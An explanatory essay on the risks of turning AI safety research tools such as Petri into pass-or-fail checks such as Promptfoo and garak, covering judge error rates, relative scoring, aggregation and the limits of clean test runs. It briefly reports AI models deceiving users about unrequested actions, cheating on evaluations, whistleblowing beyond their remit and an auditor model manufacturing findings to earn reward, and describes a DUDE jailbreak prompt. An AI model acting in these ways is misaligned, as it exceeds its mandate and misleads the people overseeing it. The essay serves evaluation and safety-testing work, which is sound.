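# Risks of turning AI safety research probes into pass-or-fail developer checks

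## From research probe to developer check

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, test how capable the models are and whether they lie to users, help with crimes, encourage delusions or try to avoid shutdown. Much of the testing for these behaviors starts as research. A specialist suspects a particular failure, sets up a situation in which it could occur, and studies what the model does. This kind of exploratory test is a research probe, and its output means little until the specialist has interpreted it.

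Most people who build products on language models are not safety specialists. They take another company's model, write instructions for it, connect it to a database or a mailbox, and release it as a customer-service bot or a homework tutor. Companies and open-source projects package tests for these developers in a form that ordinary software tools can run. One command runs a pass-or-fail check, which sends a set of cases to the application, turns the answers into a score, and compares the score with a fixed threshold to give a verdict. Nobody needs to look at the check unless it fails.

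A research probe and a pass-or-fail check can share most of their components, including the attack prompts and the AI models used as graders. It is unclear how much of the information a research probe provides is kept when it is converted into a check.

The word "probe" can be confusing here because it has two other meanings in the same field. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity and outputs a score for a property such as deception. Garak, a scanner from the chipmaker NVIDIA, sends a stock of attacks to a system and reports how many succeeded. In garak, a "probe" is a set of attack prompts. So "the probe found nothing" could mean that a specialist spent a week looking and found no problem, that a classifier's score fell below a cutoff, or that a batch of old attacks failed.

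### Petri, a research probe

In October 2025, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions) as open-source software. A run begins with a seed instruction, a paragraph in plain English that describes what to investigate, such as whether a model will flatter a user who is in a manic episode. An AI model called the auditor then writes the user's messages, the standing instructions a deployed model would receive, and simulated tools and their results. These make the model under test, called the target, appear to be working in a real setting, such as a company's email system. If the conversation is unproductive, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try a different approach. Another model, the judge, then scores the transcript on dimensions such as deception and sycophancy. A human uses the scores to find the most worrying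 transcripts and reads them.

The human reader matters more than the diagram suggests. In one of its first studies with the tool, Anthropic placed models as agents inside fictional organisations, gave them dull tasks such as summarising documents, and buried evidence of wrongdoing in the files. Some models tried to report it to outsiders. The researchers then varied one factor at a time and found that three had a consistent effect: how much autonomy the model's instructions gave it, whether the leadership was complicit, and how bad the wrongdoing was. But some models also tried to blow the whistle on companies that were dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggested that the models may follow the pattern of a whistleblowing story more than any steady drive to reduce harm. A whistleblowing score could not have shown this, because someone had to suspect the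 cause and write the clean water scenario to test it.

That first release came with a pilot that tested 14 leading models on 111 seed scenarios. Anthropic called the exercise "both very provisional and extremely valuable". It warned that the scenarios were too few to explore many edge cases and that summarising behaviour as metrics is "inherently reductive". In its experience, the best results came from both tracking the numbers and reading the transcripts carefully.

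Anthropic's *Petri 2.0*, released in January 2026, added 70 seeds, for a total of 181, and measures to make the scenarios look less like tests. Each target now faced every seed twice, once with each of two auditor models, producing 362 transcripts per target. Three judge models scored every transcript, so each target received 1,086 sets of scores. Even with that many scores, the researchers used them mostly to decide which transcripts to read. xAI's Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users, and when the researchers read its transcripts, they found that it repeatedly took actions nobody had requested and then misrepresented them when questioned.

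Version 3 of Petri came out in May 2026, IT Brief New Zealand reported. It split the auditor and the target into separate components that users can adjust independently. It also added two companion tools, Bloom and Dish. Bloom measures one chosen behaviour in depth, and Dish runs the audit inside real coding-agent software, with the real instructions and tools, according to Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*. With this release, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluation. The stated reason was independence, since people elsewhere are more likely to accept the results as neutral if no AI company controls the tool. Meridian Labs now develops Petri with the Red Team of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current package has over 170 seeds and 38 judging dimensions, with scores from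 1 to 10 and conversations of up to 30 turns. A full run takes a few hours and costs a significant amount of money.

Kai Fronsdal and colleagues, who built the original at Anthropic, wrote in their launch post, *Petri*, that the tool lets researchers test a hypothesis about a model in minutes, and added, "We want more people to audit models". Anthropic has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. AISI built its own testing tool on top of it to study whether Claude models would sabotage safety research. These users are specialists with specialist questions. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, note that AI developers increasingly rely on automated audits of this sort before release, so Petri does feed into release decisions, as evidence that people weigh.

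### Promptfoo, a pass-or-fail check

Software teams automated the steps from code to release long before language models existed. In continuous integration, a server assembles the program and runs tests on it whenever a developer submits a change, and it blocks the change if a test fails. Each such run is called a build. The tests report their result through an exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes. Zero means success, and any other number stops the build.

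Promptfoo brings tests of AI applications into this system. According to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* (2026), Ian Webster was leading a language-model team at the chat company Discord when he noticed that existing security scanners could not handle a model that promised a customer something it had no authority to deliver. He wrote the first version of Promptfoo on nights and weekends. By July 2025, the company that grew out of it counted more than 125,000 developers as users. On March 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy Promptfoo and make its tests a native part of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses that run AI agents. The announcement gave neither a price nor a timetable for the integration, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI moves to bring Promptfoo into Frontier*. Promptfoo now describes itself as part of OpenAI,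 and its code remains open source.

The tool runs a developer's own test cases and also generates attacks on the application, a practice known as red-teaming. Either can be run as part of a build. According to Promptfoo's *Command line*, the program returns exit code 100 when a test fails or when the pass rate drops below a threshold, which is 100 percent unless the team lowers it. The team can also override the exit code, and setting it to zero lets the build continue even when tests fail.

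Promptfoo's *CI/CD Integration for LLM Evaluation and Security* includes a short script for teams that want a softer rule. The script stops the build if fewer than 95 percent of test cases pass. With 200 test cases, 9 failures give a pass rate of 95.5 percent, so the release proceeds whether those failures are clumsy answers or leaks of customer data. Promptfoo also supplies a snippet that stops the build if any error message contains a word such as "injection", but teams have to add it themselves.

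Promptfoo records errors separately from successes and failures, for instance when a test runs past its time limit, and the script's formula leaves them out. Suppose 60 of 100 tests time out, 39 pass and 1 fails. The formula gives 39 out of 40, or 97.5 percent, so the script passes the build even though fewer than half of the intended tests finished. Promptfoo's own exit code may well stop such a run first, but a team that has overridden that code to apply its 95 percent rule relies on the script alone.

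### Five steps of packaging

A tool maker turns something like Petri into something like that script by fixing the scenarios, fixing the judge, averaging the scores, setting a threshold and hiding the transcripts. In practice, tool makers may skip some steps or take them only partly, but this is the natural order, and each step loses some knowledge.

A developer check needs to run the same cases on every build, because otherwise a change in the score could come from a change in the test. Fixing the scenarios provides that stability but rules out follow-up questions. Petri's auditor can back out of a dead end, and the researcher using it can rewrite the seed after a surprising result, whereas a fixed list covers only what its maker thought of when writing it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, surveyed 23 red-teaming tools and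 related resources and found that those with static prompts may miss behaviour that emerges over several turns of conversation. These tools also fall behind new attacks unless an active developer updates them, and many have no such developer. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) classes fixed tests as a way to measure known risks and treats adversarial auditing as a separate activity. Some tools keep more variety by generating fresh scenarios from the description of a behaviour, as Bloom does. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* therefore asks users to cite a result together with the full configuration that produced it, which a grade alone can't include.

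Developers keep the judge fixed for a similar reason. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* warns that changing the scoring rules between two runs makes them impossible to compare. But once the judge is fixed, people stop questioning its scores. A researcher treats a score as a lead and checks it against the transcript. The earlier Petri manual, from Safety Research, which first hosted the project on GitHub, tells anyone who writes a new scoring dimension to review a sample of transcripts by hand, because a judge model may interpret the criteria differently from what the author intended. Packaged tools rarely provide for this kind of review. More than half of the evaluation tools in CSET's survey used AI models as scorers, and none explicitly provided for human scoring. Without human review, developers don't know how often the judge errs or on which kinds of answers.

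An average doesn't show how scores are distributed across scenarios. For example, if one model scores 2 on all 180 scenarios and another scores 1 on 160 and 10 on the other 20, both average 2 on Petri's scale, where 10 is worst. The first model is slightly off everywhere, but the second does something terrible in 20 scenarios, and a developer would want to know which ones. An average can also include runs in which the test itself failed. Meridian Labs advises users to look first at a handful of scores that concern the audit rather than the target, such as whether the auditor set up a coherent scenario, and to drop or repeat the samples where it did not.

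The threshold then reduces the result to pass or fail, discarding its distance from the cutoff and the uncertainty around it. The 95 percent in Promptfoo's script is a sample value, and the documentation gives no reason for it. A safety threshold would need a justification based on how much harm a failure does and how often real use will cause one. Petri's numbers would be a particularly poor basis for a threshold because its developers consider them meaningful mainly in comparison with one another.

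If the transcripts are hidden, developers can't discover that any of this went wrong. In *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes using transcript analysis to find and fix cases where models had cheated on its tests. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* presents a tool that searches transcripts for broken test environments, refusals and signs that the model recognised the test, any of which can occur in a run with a respectable score. Promptfoo saves detailed results by default, and one of its sample scripts posts a link to them beside the pass rate. It also has settings that strip the model's answers from the record, to protect sensitive data or save memory. More often, the transcripts are available but go unread, because a passing build gives a busy developer no reason to click the link. A curious person can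 still undo the earlier steps by regrading the answers or looking at the spread behind the average, but only while the transcripts exist.

### Errors in both directions

A false negative is a real failure that the judge misses, and a false positive is a harmless answer that it flags. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless answers that it does not flag. The invented counts below are for 1,000 answers, 50 of which are real failures.

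| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failure | 40 | 10 (false negatives) | 50 |
| Harmless answer | 95 (false positives) | 855 | 950 |

Sensitivity here is 40 out of 50, or 80 percent, and specificity is 855 out of 950, or 90 percent. Yet only 40 of the 135 flagged answers, about 30 percent, are real failures. Harmless answers are so much more common than failures that even a 10 percent error rate among them produces 95 false alarms.

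If the build requires a 95 percent pass rate, this judge will stop it, because only 86.5 percent of answers pass. The judge would stop the build even if the application had no real failures, because it would still flag about a tenth of the answers, leaving a pass rate of 90 percent. The team will soon conclude that the judge is too strict. If the team switches to a judge with 99 percent specificity and 40 percent sensitivity, the new judge will flag 20 real failures and nine or ten harmless answers. The pass rate will rise to 97 percent, and the unchanged application will be released with 30 real failures unflagged.

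The terms "false positive" and "false negative" also apply to a whole check. A clean result is a run that reports no failures, or fewer than the threshold allows. It is a false negative if the application does fail in use. Calculating either error rate requires cases where the right answer is already known, and a build does not supply them.

False positives can also come from the auditor. Rosu and Wang trained a model to conduct audits and at first rewarded it with a score derived from Petri's. The model learned to manufacture alarming findings, and they later had to mix in targets with nothing to hide to keep false alarms low. A specialist who reads a transcript might spot a manufactured finding, but a check that only compares scores with a threshold would count it as real.

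### The case for packaging

The most obvious reason to package tests anyway is that specialists are scarce and reading transcripts is slow. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, an independent evaluation group, investigated a hack by a swarm of AI agents. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). METR's small team handed most of the reading to AI models and spent roughly $400,000 on it. A five-person company with a booking assistant won't hire someone to read transcripts every time it edits a prompt. Building evaluations by hand can also limit coverage, the range of failures and conditions that a test exercises. According to Fronsdal and colleagues, it takes so much engineering that a team may manage only a few evaluations, and will then miss much of what matters.

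Packaged tests are also good at catching regressions, where something that used to work stops working. Suppose a developer shortens a customer-service bot's instructions and accidentally deletes the line about not revealing other people's orders. A test that passed yesterday now fails, so the developer can fix the mistake before it reaches a customer. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), one of Promptfoo's core functions is to let organisations compare outputs across model versions or configurations before releasing an update. This is probably the soundest use of a pass-or-fail check, because the test does not have to measure safety in any absolute sense, and a biased judge does less damage than usual since it applies the same bias to both runs.

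It is hard to tell from the figures above how many developers would otherwise test nothing. Webster's account of the gap at Discord suggests that even a well-staffed team had few tools available, and CSET observes that teams with limited coding skills can only use tools with ready-made interfaces. Without a crude check, those teams are unlikely to run a Petri audit and have a researcher review the results. Anthropic has caveats about its own metrics, but thinks that even coarse ones help to decide where to look first.

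One less technical reason OpenAI bought Promptfoo is that businesses deploying agents need records of what they tested, for oversight and compliance. An automated check produces such a record on every run, whereas a researcher's impressions from reading transcripts are harder to document.

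## How a scanner turns answers into a grade

Garak's developers publish its code and the data behind its grades, so anyone can follow a scan from start to finish. By default, garak sends a model every set of attack prompts and uses each set's recommended judges to evaluate the answers. The scan produces grades from 1 (worst) to 5, and one more command reduces them to a single number.

### From answers to an attack success rate

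A sample log in NVIDIA's *Viewing Audit Job Results* contains one attack on a small DeepSeek model. The prompt tells the model to play DUDE, a character who has no rules and must never refuse. DUDE starts with 36 points, loses 4 for each refusal, and dies when they run out. Garak sent this prompt five times. The model politely declined twice. Two other times, it adopted the character and promised to answer anything, but said nothing harmful because the prompt didn't include a question. In the remaining answer, it gave vague steps for building a text generator without restrictions.

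It is hard to say how many of these five attacks succeeded. A judge that checks for refusals would count three successes (60 percent), one that checks for the character's name at the start of the answer would count two (40 percent), and one that checks for dangerous content would count none (0 percent). The log lists the attack's goal as making the model disregard its instructions, which favours a higher count, but a developer who sees only the attack success rate doesn't know that.

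Garak calculates an attack success rate for each pairing of an attack set with a judge. The pass rate is the remainder, so an attack success rate of 40 percent means a pass rate of 60 percent. (Garak also has a harsher measure, which counts a prompt as successful if any of its repeated attempts works.)

The choice of judge matters just as much in garak's real data. Its developers ran the attacks on 23 models as a baseline for new results. One attack set, dan.AutoDANCached, consists of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model to break its rules. The baseline data include results for this set from two judges. One searches the answers for a marker such as "[DAN]", which some jailbreaks tell the model to print. It found no successful attack on any model, so the average pass rate is 100 percent. The other searches for stock refusal phrases and counts any answer without them as a successful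 attack, which gives an average pass rate of 67 percent.

The second judge may well fail too many answers, because an answer that doesn't refuse can still be harmless nonsense. But a perfect score from the first judge carries almost no information, since every reference model earned one. NVIDIA's sample report shows a 100 percent pass rate on dan.AutoDANCached from this judge, which looks for markers, and labels the result "minimal risk".

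### Grades relative to other models

Some attacks are much harder to resist than others, so it is difficult to tell whether a pass rate of 60 percent is good. Garak therefore also calculates a Z-score, which compares the model with the reference set. Garak's *Calibration* defines it as the model's pass rate minus the reference models' mean pass rate, divided by the standard deviation of their pass rates (a measure of their spread). Zero is average, and anything above +1 counts as "much better than average". Garak grades the pass rate and the Z-score separately. Garak's *Reporting* treats the top 15 percent of relative scores as great and the bottom 15 percent as terrible, which on a bell curve means scores above about +1.04 and below about −1.04.

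The table combines reference values from garak's data with invented pass rates for a model under test.

| Attack set and judge | Reference mean | Standard deviation | Model's pass rate | Z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dan.DanInTheWild, refusal phrases | 38.4% | 20.3 points | 60% | +1.1 |
| latentinjection.LatentJailbreak, toxicity classifier | 96.9% | 6.8 points | 88% | −1.3 |
| dan.Ablation_Dan_11_0, marker | 40.5% | 46.4 points | 0% | −0.9 |

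On the jailbreaks in the first row, the model fails 40 percent of the time but still lands in the top group, because most of the reference models do worse. The grade helps someone choose between models, but a company whose bot faces these jailbreaks will still have a bot that fails that often. The model in the second row blocks nearly 90 percent of attacks but lands in the bottom group.

In the third row, the model fails every attempt, yet its Z-score stays above −1, so no result on this attack could count as "much worse than average". Most of the reference models block this attack either nearly always or hardly ever, which makes the standard deviation very large. A Z-score is easy to interpret only when the scores roughly follow a bell curve. Garak's developers test for this, and by their own figures the bell curve is a very poor fit for this attack.

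A model's relative grade can also change when the reference data changes, even if the model stays the same. On May 22, 2025, the reference mean for dan.Ablation_Dan_11_0, scored by the judge that looks for refusal phrases, was 36.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 31.2 points. Five days later, the mean was 39.5 percent and the standard deviation 33.2 points. The change is consistent with adding results from one model that blocked every attempt. A model with a pass rate of 70 percent would have scored +1.06 on the old data and +0.92 on the new, dropping out of the top group. If NVIDIA switched to stronger reference models with a mean of 80 percent and a standard deviation of 10 points on dan.DanInTheWild, the relative score for the 60 percent in the table's first row would fall from +1.1 to −2.

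Garak's developers know about this problem. They want recent models in the set because old ones are too easy to beat, but frequent updates make it hard to compare one scan with the next. They also prefer models that anyone can download, which are easiest to test, and want no more than two from one provider. The May 2025 set exceeds that limit, with three models from Meta and three from Alibaba's Qwen team. It includes OpenAI's GPT-4o but no Claude or Gemini model. NVIDIA's sample scan from November 2025 still used this set, so a good relative grade in that scan means the model did well compared with mostly open models from early 2025 or before.

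The two kinds of score can be confusing side by side. In the same sample report, the perfect pass rate on dan.AutoDANCached is labelled "minimal risk", while the Z-score of 0.0 next to it is labelled "elevated risk". The Z-score is zero because every reference model also got 100 percent.

### From many grades to one number

A typical scan produces dozens of grades. When garak combines them, it takes the minimum, so a group with nine 5s and a single 1 gets a 1. The developers chose this so that averages would not hide important failures. Taking the minimum also means that a model with a great Z-score, which compares it with other models, but a terrible pass rate gets the grade for its pass rate. The drawback is that the harshest judge determines the result, so one judge that wrongly flags most answers can pull down a whole group. A judge that misses most failures has no effect on the minimum.

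Many users wanted simpler results. In August 2025, garak developer leondz (2025) proposed a single score in *reporting* for people who are not security experts and could not tell from the separate results whether a model was good or bad. Leondz ruled out a percentage because 100 percent would suggest that a system is fully secure, which garak can never show. Garak's ordinary report does give pass rates as percentages, and it labels 100 percent "minimal risk". The developers adopted the new score in January 2026.

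garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* sets out the calculation. For each pairing of attack set and judge, garak takes the lower of the absolute and relative grades. It then sorts the pairings into tiers by importance, ignores everything below the second tier, and computes a harmonic mean for each of the top two. A harmonic mean is an average that leans toward the low values. The top tier counts twice as much as the second in the final score, which runs from 1.0 to 5.0.

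The minimum therefore applies only within each pairing, and the scanner then averages the scores. Suppose the top tier has 50 pairings, and a model gets a 5 on 49 of them and a 1 on the last. The harmonic mean is 4.6. If the model gets only 5s in the second tier, its final score is 4.8, although it is highly vulnerable to one of the attacks the developers consider most important. A team that blocks builds scoring below 4.5 would release this model.

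The developers expect people to misuse the score by relying on it in place of the full report, and they advise: "Do not do this, do not let other people do this". They also warn that no garak score is stable over time, and that the single number will most likely get worse with newer versions of garak even if the model stays the same. The program prints a checksum, a short code that differs when two scores are not comparable. A build script that compares the score with a fixed limit will not detect this difference unless someone adds a step to compare checksums.

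### Scores that depend on the mix of scenarios

Petri does not use Z-scores, but its scores are also meaningful mainly in comparison with one another. When Anthropic presented the Petri 2.0 results, it explained that a score's absolute value depends on the share of seed scenarios that could plausibly bring out the behaviour, which is "largely arbitrary".

For instance, suppose a library has 111 scenarios, 12 of which give a model a reason to lie, and the model lies in 6 of those 12. Its rate of deception is 6 out of 111, or 5.4 percent. The maintainers then add 70 scenarios about other subjects, in which the model has no reason to lie. The rate falls to 6 out of 181, or 3.3 percent. A check with a 5 percent limit would fail the model before the update and pass it afterwards, though the model still lies in half of the scenarios that give it a reason to.

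A fixed threshold therefore keeps the same meaning only if the list of scenarios stays the same. Even then, it isn't a limit on how often the model fails in use, because nobody chose the scenarios to match how often such situations come up.

The grade also depends on how strong the auditor is. SimpleAudit, a tool built by researchers at the Norwegian research institute Simula, uses an auditor and a judge, as Petri does. Simula's *Testing AI safety when no benchmarks exist* reports that an auditor that is too capable pushes every target's score toward zero and hides the differences between targets. The researchers also compared the Norwegian model Borealis with Google's Gemma 3. Borealis did better on healthcare and public services, and Gemma did better on several Norwegian-language scenarios, so which model had the better overall score would have depended on how many scenarios of each kind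 the researchers had written.

### What judge errors do to a rate

Everything so far has taken the judge's labels as given. But a judge with known sensitivity and specificity distorts a failure rate in a predictable way:

reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

The first part of the sum is the real failures the judge catches, and the second is the harmless answers it flags by mistake. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for the share of correct answers, and the formula works equally well for failures.

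Suppose an application fails in 10 percent of cases, and the judge never flags a harmless answer (specificity 1) but catches only a fifth of the failures (sensitivity 0.2). The reported failure rate is 0.10 × 0.2 + 0.90 × 0, or 2 percent, which is well below a limit of 5 percent. With this judge, an application would pass at any true failure rate up to 25 percent.

Running more tests does not help. With 1,000 answers, the usual 95 percent confidence interval around the reported 2 percent runs from about 1 to 3 percent. The whole interval is below the limit and far below the true rate of 10 percent. This interval accounts only for chance variation in which answers the test collected. garak prints such intervals, but they account for the judge's errors only if someone has measured the judge's error rate. Otherwise, the calculation assumes that the judge makes no errors.

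garak's developers have tested some of its judges, but not all. *Detector Quality Metrics* describes how they test these judges against labelled answers and rank them by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of real failures a judge catches with the share of its flags that are right. The judge in the example would get an F1 of 0.33, which the developers class as "poor". But some of the labels they test against come from AI models.

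Judges also err in the other direction. The judge in the earlier table, with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent, turned a true failure rate of 5 percent into a reported 13.5 percent. By the formula, this judge overstates any true rate below one third and understates any rate above it. It also shrinks differences between rates, so if a developer fixes a bug and the true rate falls by 10 points, the reported rate falls by only 7. The shrinkage factor is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which statisticians call Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags answers at random.

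Anyone who knows the two error rates can reverse the formula to recover the true rate. In the first example, dividing the reported 2 percent by the sensitivity of 0.2 gives the true rate of 10 percent. Estimating the error rates is harder because it requires answers labelled by humans. For a judge that correctly classified 90 percent of correct answers and 70 percent of incorrect ones, Lee and colleagues needed about 200 labelled answers to estimate a rate to within about 5 percentage points either way. That is a lot of labelling for a small team, and an error of 5 points is still far too large to check a limit of 5 percent.

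The correction is also least reliable for bad judges, where it is needed most. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that as J shrinks, the same mistake in the estimated error rates shifts the corrected result more. Suppose the team with the weak judge labels 50 real failures and finds that the judge caught 10, as expected. In a sample of that size, the judge could easily have caught 6, which would have made the corrected failure rate 17 percent, or 14, which would have made it 7 percent.

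### How often scanner judges are wrong

*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) was the first hands-on comparison of these scanners. Researchers at the Japanese technology company Fujitsu tested garak, Microsoft's PyRIT, Meta's CyberSecEval and a scanner from the company Giskard. They ran about 5,000 attack prompts against four models and labelled more than 1,000 of the answers by hand. Every scanner's judges made notable errors, and in the worst case they got 37 percent of the answers wrong. For one group of garak's attacks on Cohere's Command R model, the reported attack success rate was 23 percent, with a margin of error of 26 percentage points.

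Some of the mistakes were very simple and came from judges that used basic word-matching rules. One judge counted the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, so it marked an answer as safe in which the model offered to produce unethical content. A garak judge looked for the text "ANTI-DAN:" and missed a successful attack because the model had left out the colon.

Judges that were language models did better overall but made odd mistakes of their own. One attack called for two answers, one normal and one jailbroken. The model refused in the first and gave detailed advice on hiding one's tracks online in the second. The judge identified the advice but still marked the whole answer as safe, on the grounds that any refusal was enough. In another case, a model correctly refused to help someone hack a school's computers, but the judge marked it as a failure because the scanner had added a requirement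 of its own, that the model also offer users a way to report problems.

In March 2026, two of the Fujitsu researchers returned to garak with two new co-authors. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) examines how far a scanner's results depend on the judge alone. The researchers ran 25 attack categories from garak 0.13.2 against Mistral Small, Cohere's Command A and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. They used up to 100 prompts per category and ran each scan three times, which gave about 23,000 answers. They set the models to answer with as little randomness as possible. Of garak's built-in judges, 82 percent still followed fixed rules such as matching words.

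The researchers gave every answer to two judges, garak's default for that attack and the language model Grok 4.1 with general instructions for recognising a successful attack. They then calculated the disagreement rate for each category:

disagreement = number of answers that the two judges label differently ÷ number of answers

Since both judges saw the same answers, the model under test could not have caused any difference between their grades. The researchers flagged the 22 of 25 categories in which disagreement exceeded 5 percent. In six categories, the judges disagreed on more than half of the answers. Disagreement ranged from 1.3 percent in a category called Continuation to 97 percent in one called Misleading.

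Disagreement doesn't reveal which judge is right, so the researchers had a third model, GPT-5.2, label the answers in the 22 flagged categories without seeing the other verdicts. They used its labels as the reference. Garak's default judges matched those labels 72 percent of the time and Grok 89 percent, but the rates varied widely between categories.

| Attack category | Default judge's accuracy | Grok 4.1's accuracy |
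|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| MalwareGen | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Divergence | 37.0% | 100.0% |
| Topic | 51.2% | 59.5% |
| TAP | 82.1% | 74.6% |
| Leak Replay | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| Snowball | 99.0% | 99.3% |

The default judge for Misleading is right only 2 percent of the time. The default judge for MalwareGen, which asks the model to write malicious software, is wrong about four answers in five, and a developer might especially want to know whether a model will do this. In four categories, including TAP and Leak Replay, the fixed rules did better than Grok. Leak Replay tests whether a model can reproduce text from its training data, and a simple text match is a natural way to check that. Neither judge did well on Topic, which tests whether a model will engage with controversial subjects. Erez and colleagues suggest that when both judges do badly, the definition of a successful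 attack may be unclear. In that case, someone has to decide what the test is for before a better judge can help.

Accuracy combines both kinds of error. A judge that is 72 percent accurate could be missing real failures, flagging harmless answers, or both, and the formula for the reported rate uses the two error rates separately. So although the study shows that garak's default rates are unreliable, a developer can't tell from its accuracy table whether a particular rate is too high or too low.

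The researchers estimated how far off a rate could be. For each attack, they took the share of answers on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed, then added it to and subtracted it from the attack success rate. The margin reached 33 points each way, so with a reported rate of 40 percent, the true rate could be anywhere from 7 to 73 percent. This is a worst case, because a missed failure and a false alarm cancel out in the total. But this margin is for Grok as the judge, and the same calculation would often give a much wider range for the default judges.

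Better judging was cheap. A full scan cost roughly $15, and using Grok for every category added $5.25. Most of the benefit came from replacing a few of the worst judges, which raised accuracy from 72 to about 82 percent for an extra 15 cents. Accuracy peaked at 89.9 percent with 17 judges replaced, then fell slightly as Grok began to replace fixed rules that worked better in their categories. The researchers needed GPT-5.2's labels to identify which judges to replace, and these prices exclude that cost. Even so, expense is unlikely to explain why developers keep the default judges.

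The study's main weakness is that it uses another language model, GPT-5.2, as its reference. To check GPT-5.2, the paper's first author labelled 200 answers by hand and agreed with it on 93 percent of them. GPT-5.2 wrongly counted ten attacks as successful and missed four successful ones. The agreement is decent, but the labels came from one person who was also running the study. The sample also had only about eight answers for each of the 25 categories, so the accuracy figures for individual categories rest on very little human checking. Three of the four missed attacks were in the Topic category, where GPT-5.2 may be no more accurate than the judges it was used to grade.

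Some of Grok's lead may also come from using GPT-5.2 as the reference. GPT-5.2's instructions were to count an attack as successful if the answer "meaningfully complies" with the goal, whereas a fixed rule may require an exact string. Two language models that judge by general meaning will tend to agree with each other and disagree with the rule, even when the rule works as intended. This could explain part of the gap between 72 and 89 percent, but not an accuracy of 2 percent. It also doesn't affect the disagreement rates, which don't depend on GPT-5.2.

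### Comparing two models with the same judge

If absolute rates are this unreliable, developers might use a scanner only to compare models and rely on the judge's bias cancelling out, as it largely does in regression tests. Simula's researchers found some support for this. In their tests, the choice of judge strongly affected the absolute scores but mattered less when comparing two models under the same setup.

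*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) offers a sensible way to check whether a tool can compare models without labelled answers. The study compared a safe model with an "abliterated" one, meaning a model whose tendency to refuse has been removed, to see whether their scores differed. It also checked that differences between the target models affected the scores more than the choice of auditor or judge did, and that repeated runs gave similar results. Both SimpleAudit and Petri met these conditions. However, a tool that can tell a safe model from one stripped of its refusals may still struggle to distinguish two ordinary models with similar levels of safety.

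The errors cancel only if the judge makes them at the same rate for both models. Suppose model A fails bluntly in 10 percent of cases, and the judge catches 80 percent of those failures. Model B fails in 15 percent of cases but surrounds the harmful content with polite disclaimers, so the judge catches only 40 percent. If the judge never flags a harmless answer, the reported failure rates are 8 percent for A and 6 percent for B, and the more dangerous model gets the better grade.

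Fiedler found differences of this kind in real data, although the judges were grading exam answers, not looking for safety failures. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers from one model, Qwen 2.5, and only 0.09, barely better than guessing, for answers from another, Gemma 3. Correcting the scores with error rates measured on only one of the models could make the comparison less accurate, and in one biology comparison the corrected scores put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. Uncorrected scores could also rank the models wrongly. On math questions, the two models' true accuracy differed by 0.3 points, but Mistral Large's raw labels showed a 4.6-point gap in the opposite direction.

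A developer who changes one line of a bot's instructions and reruns the scan is fairly safe from this problem, because the bot's answers will probably keep much the same style. Switching the bot to a different company's model is riskier, because the new model may refuse, hedge and comply in different words, and the judge may grade one model's answers much more accurately than the other's.

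## What a clean result shows

If an application passes all 100 of its test cases and the judge makes no mistakes, the developer can rule out a very high failure rate on similar cases. But 100 cases are far too few to detect a failure that happens once in 10,000 uses, and a popular application may get that many uses in an hour.

### What 100 clean trials rule out

If an application fails in a share p of cases, its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. With a failure rate of 3 percent and 100 trials, the chance is 0.97^100, or just under 5 percent. A higher rate would make a clean run even less likely, so statisticians call 3 percent the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. For other numbers of trials, the bound is approximately

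upper bound = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of this rule at a time when some were reporting series of keyhole operations without a single death or complication. The rule works well for more than about 30 trials.

A failure rate of 3 percent would produce 30,000 failures in a million similar uses. The true number could be much lower, or zero, because the bound is only the highest rate reasonably compatible with the result. The developer would need about 30,000 clean trials to lower the bound to 1 in 10,000. Most test suites are much smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examined eight widely used suites, the largest with 2,100 cases. A clean run on that suite gives an upper bound of 1 in 701. On AdvBench,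 a well-known set of 520 harmful requests, it gives 1 in 174. These figures assume that the judge catches every failure. If it caught only a fifth of them, the bound after 100 clean trials would be about 15 percent.

The trials must also be independent, and often they aren't. Test makers tend to write a few templates and produce many variations of each. A model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others, so another variation adds less information than a new case would. Kaur applies a standard correction:

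effective number of trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of variations per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. For 100 prompts, made up of 25 variations on each of four templates, a correlation of only 0.1 reduces the effective number of prompts to 29 and raises the upper bound from 3 percent to about 10 percent. This is an approximation, but any positive correlation makes a clean run easier to get by luck.

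### Tests that do not resemble real use

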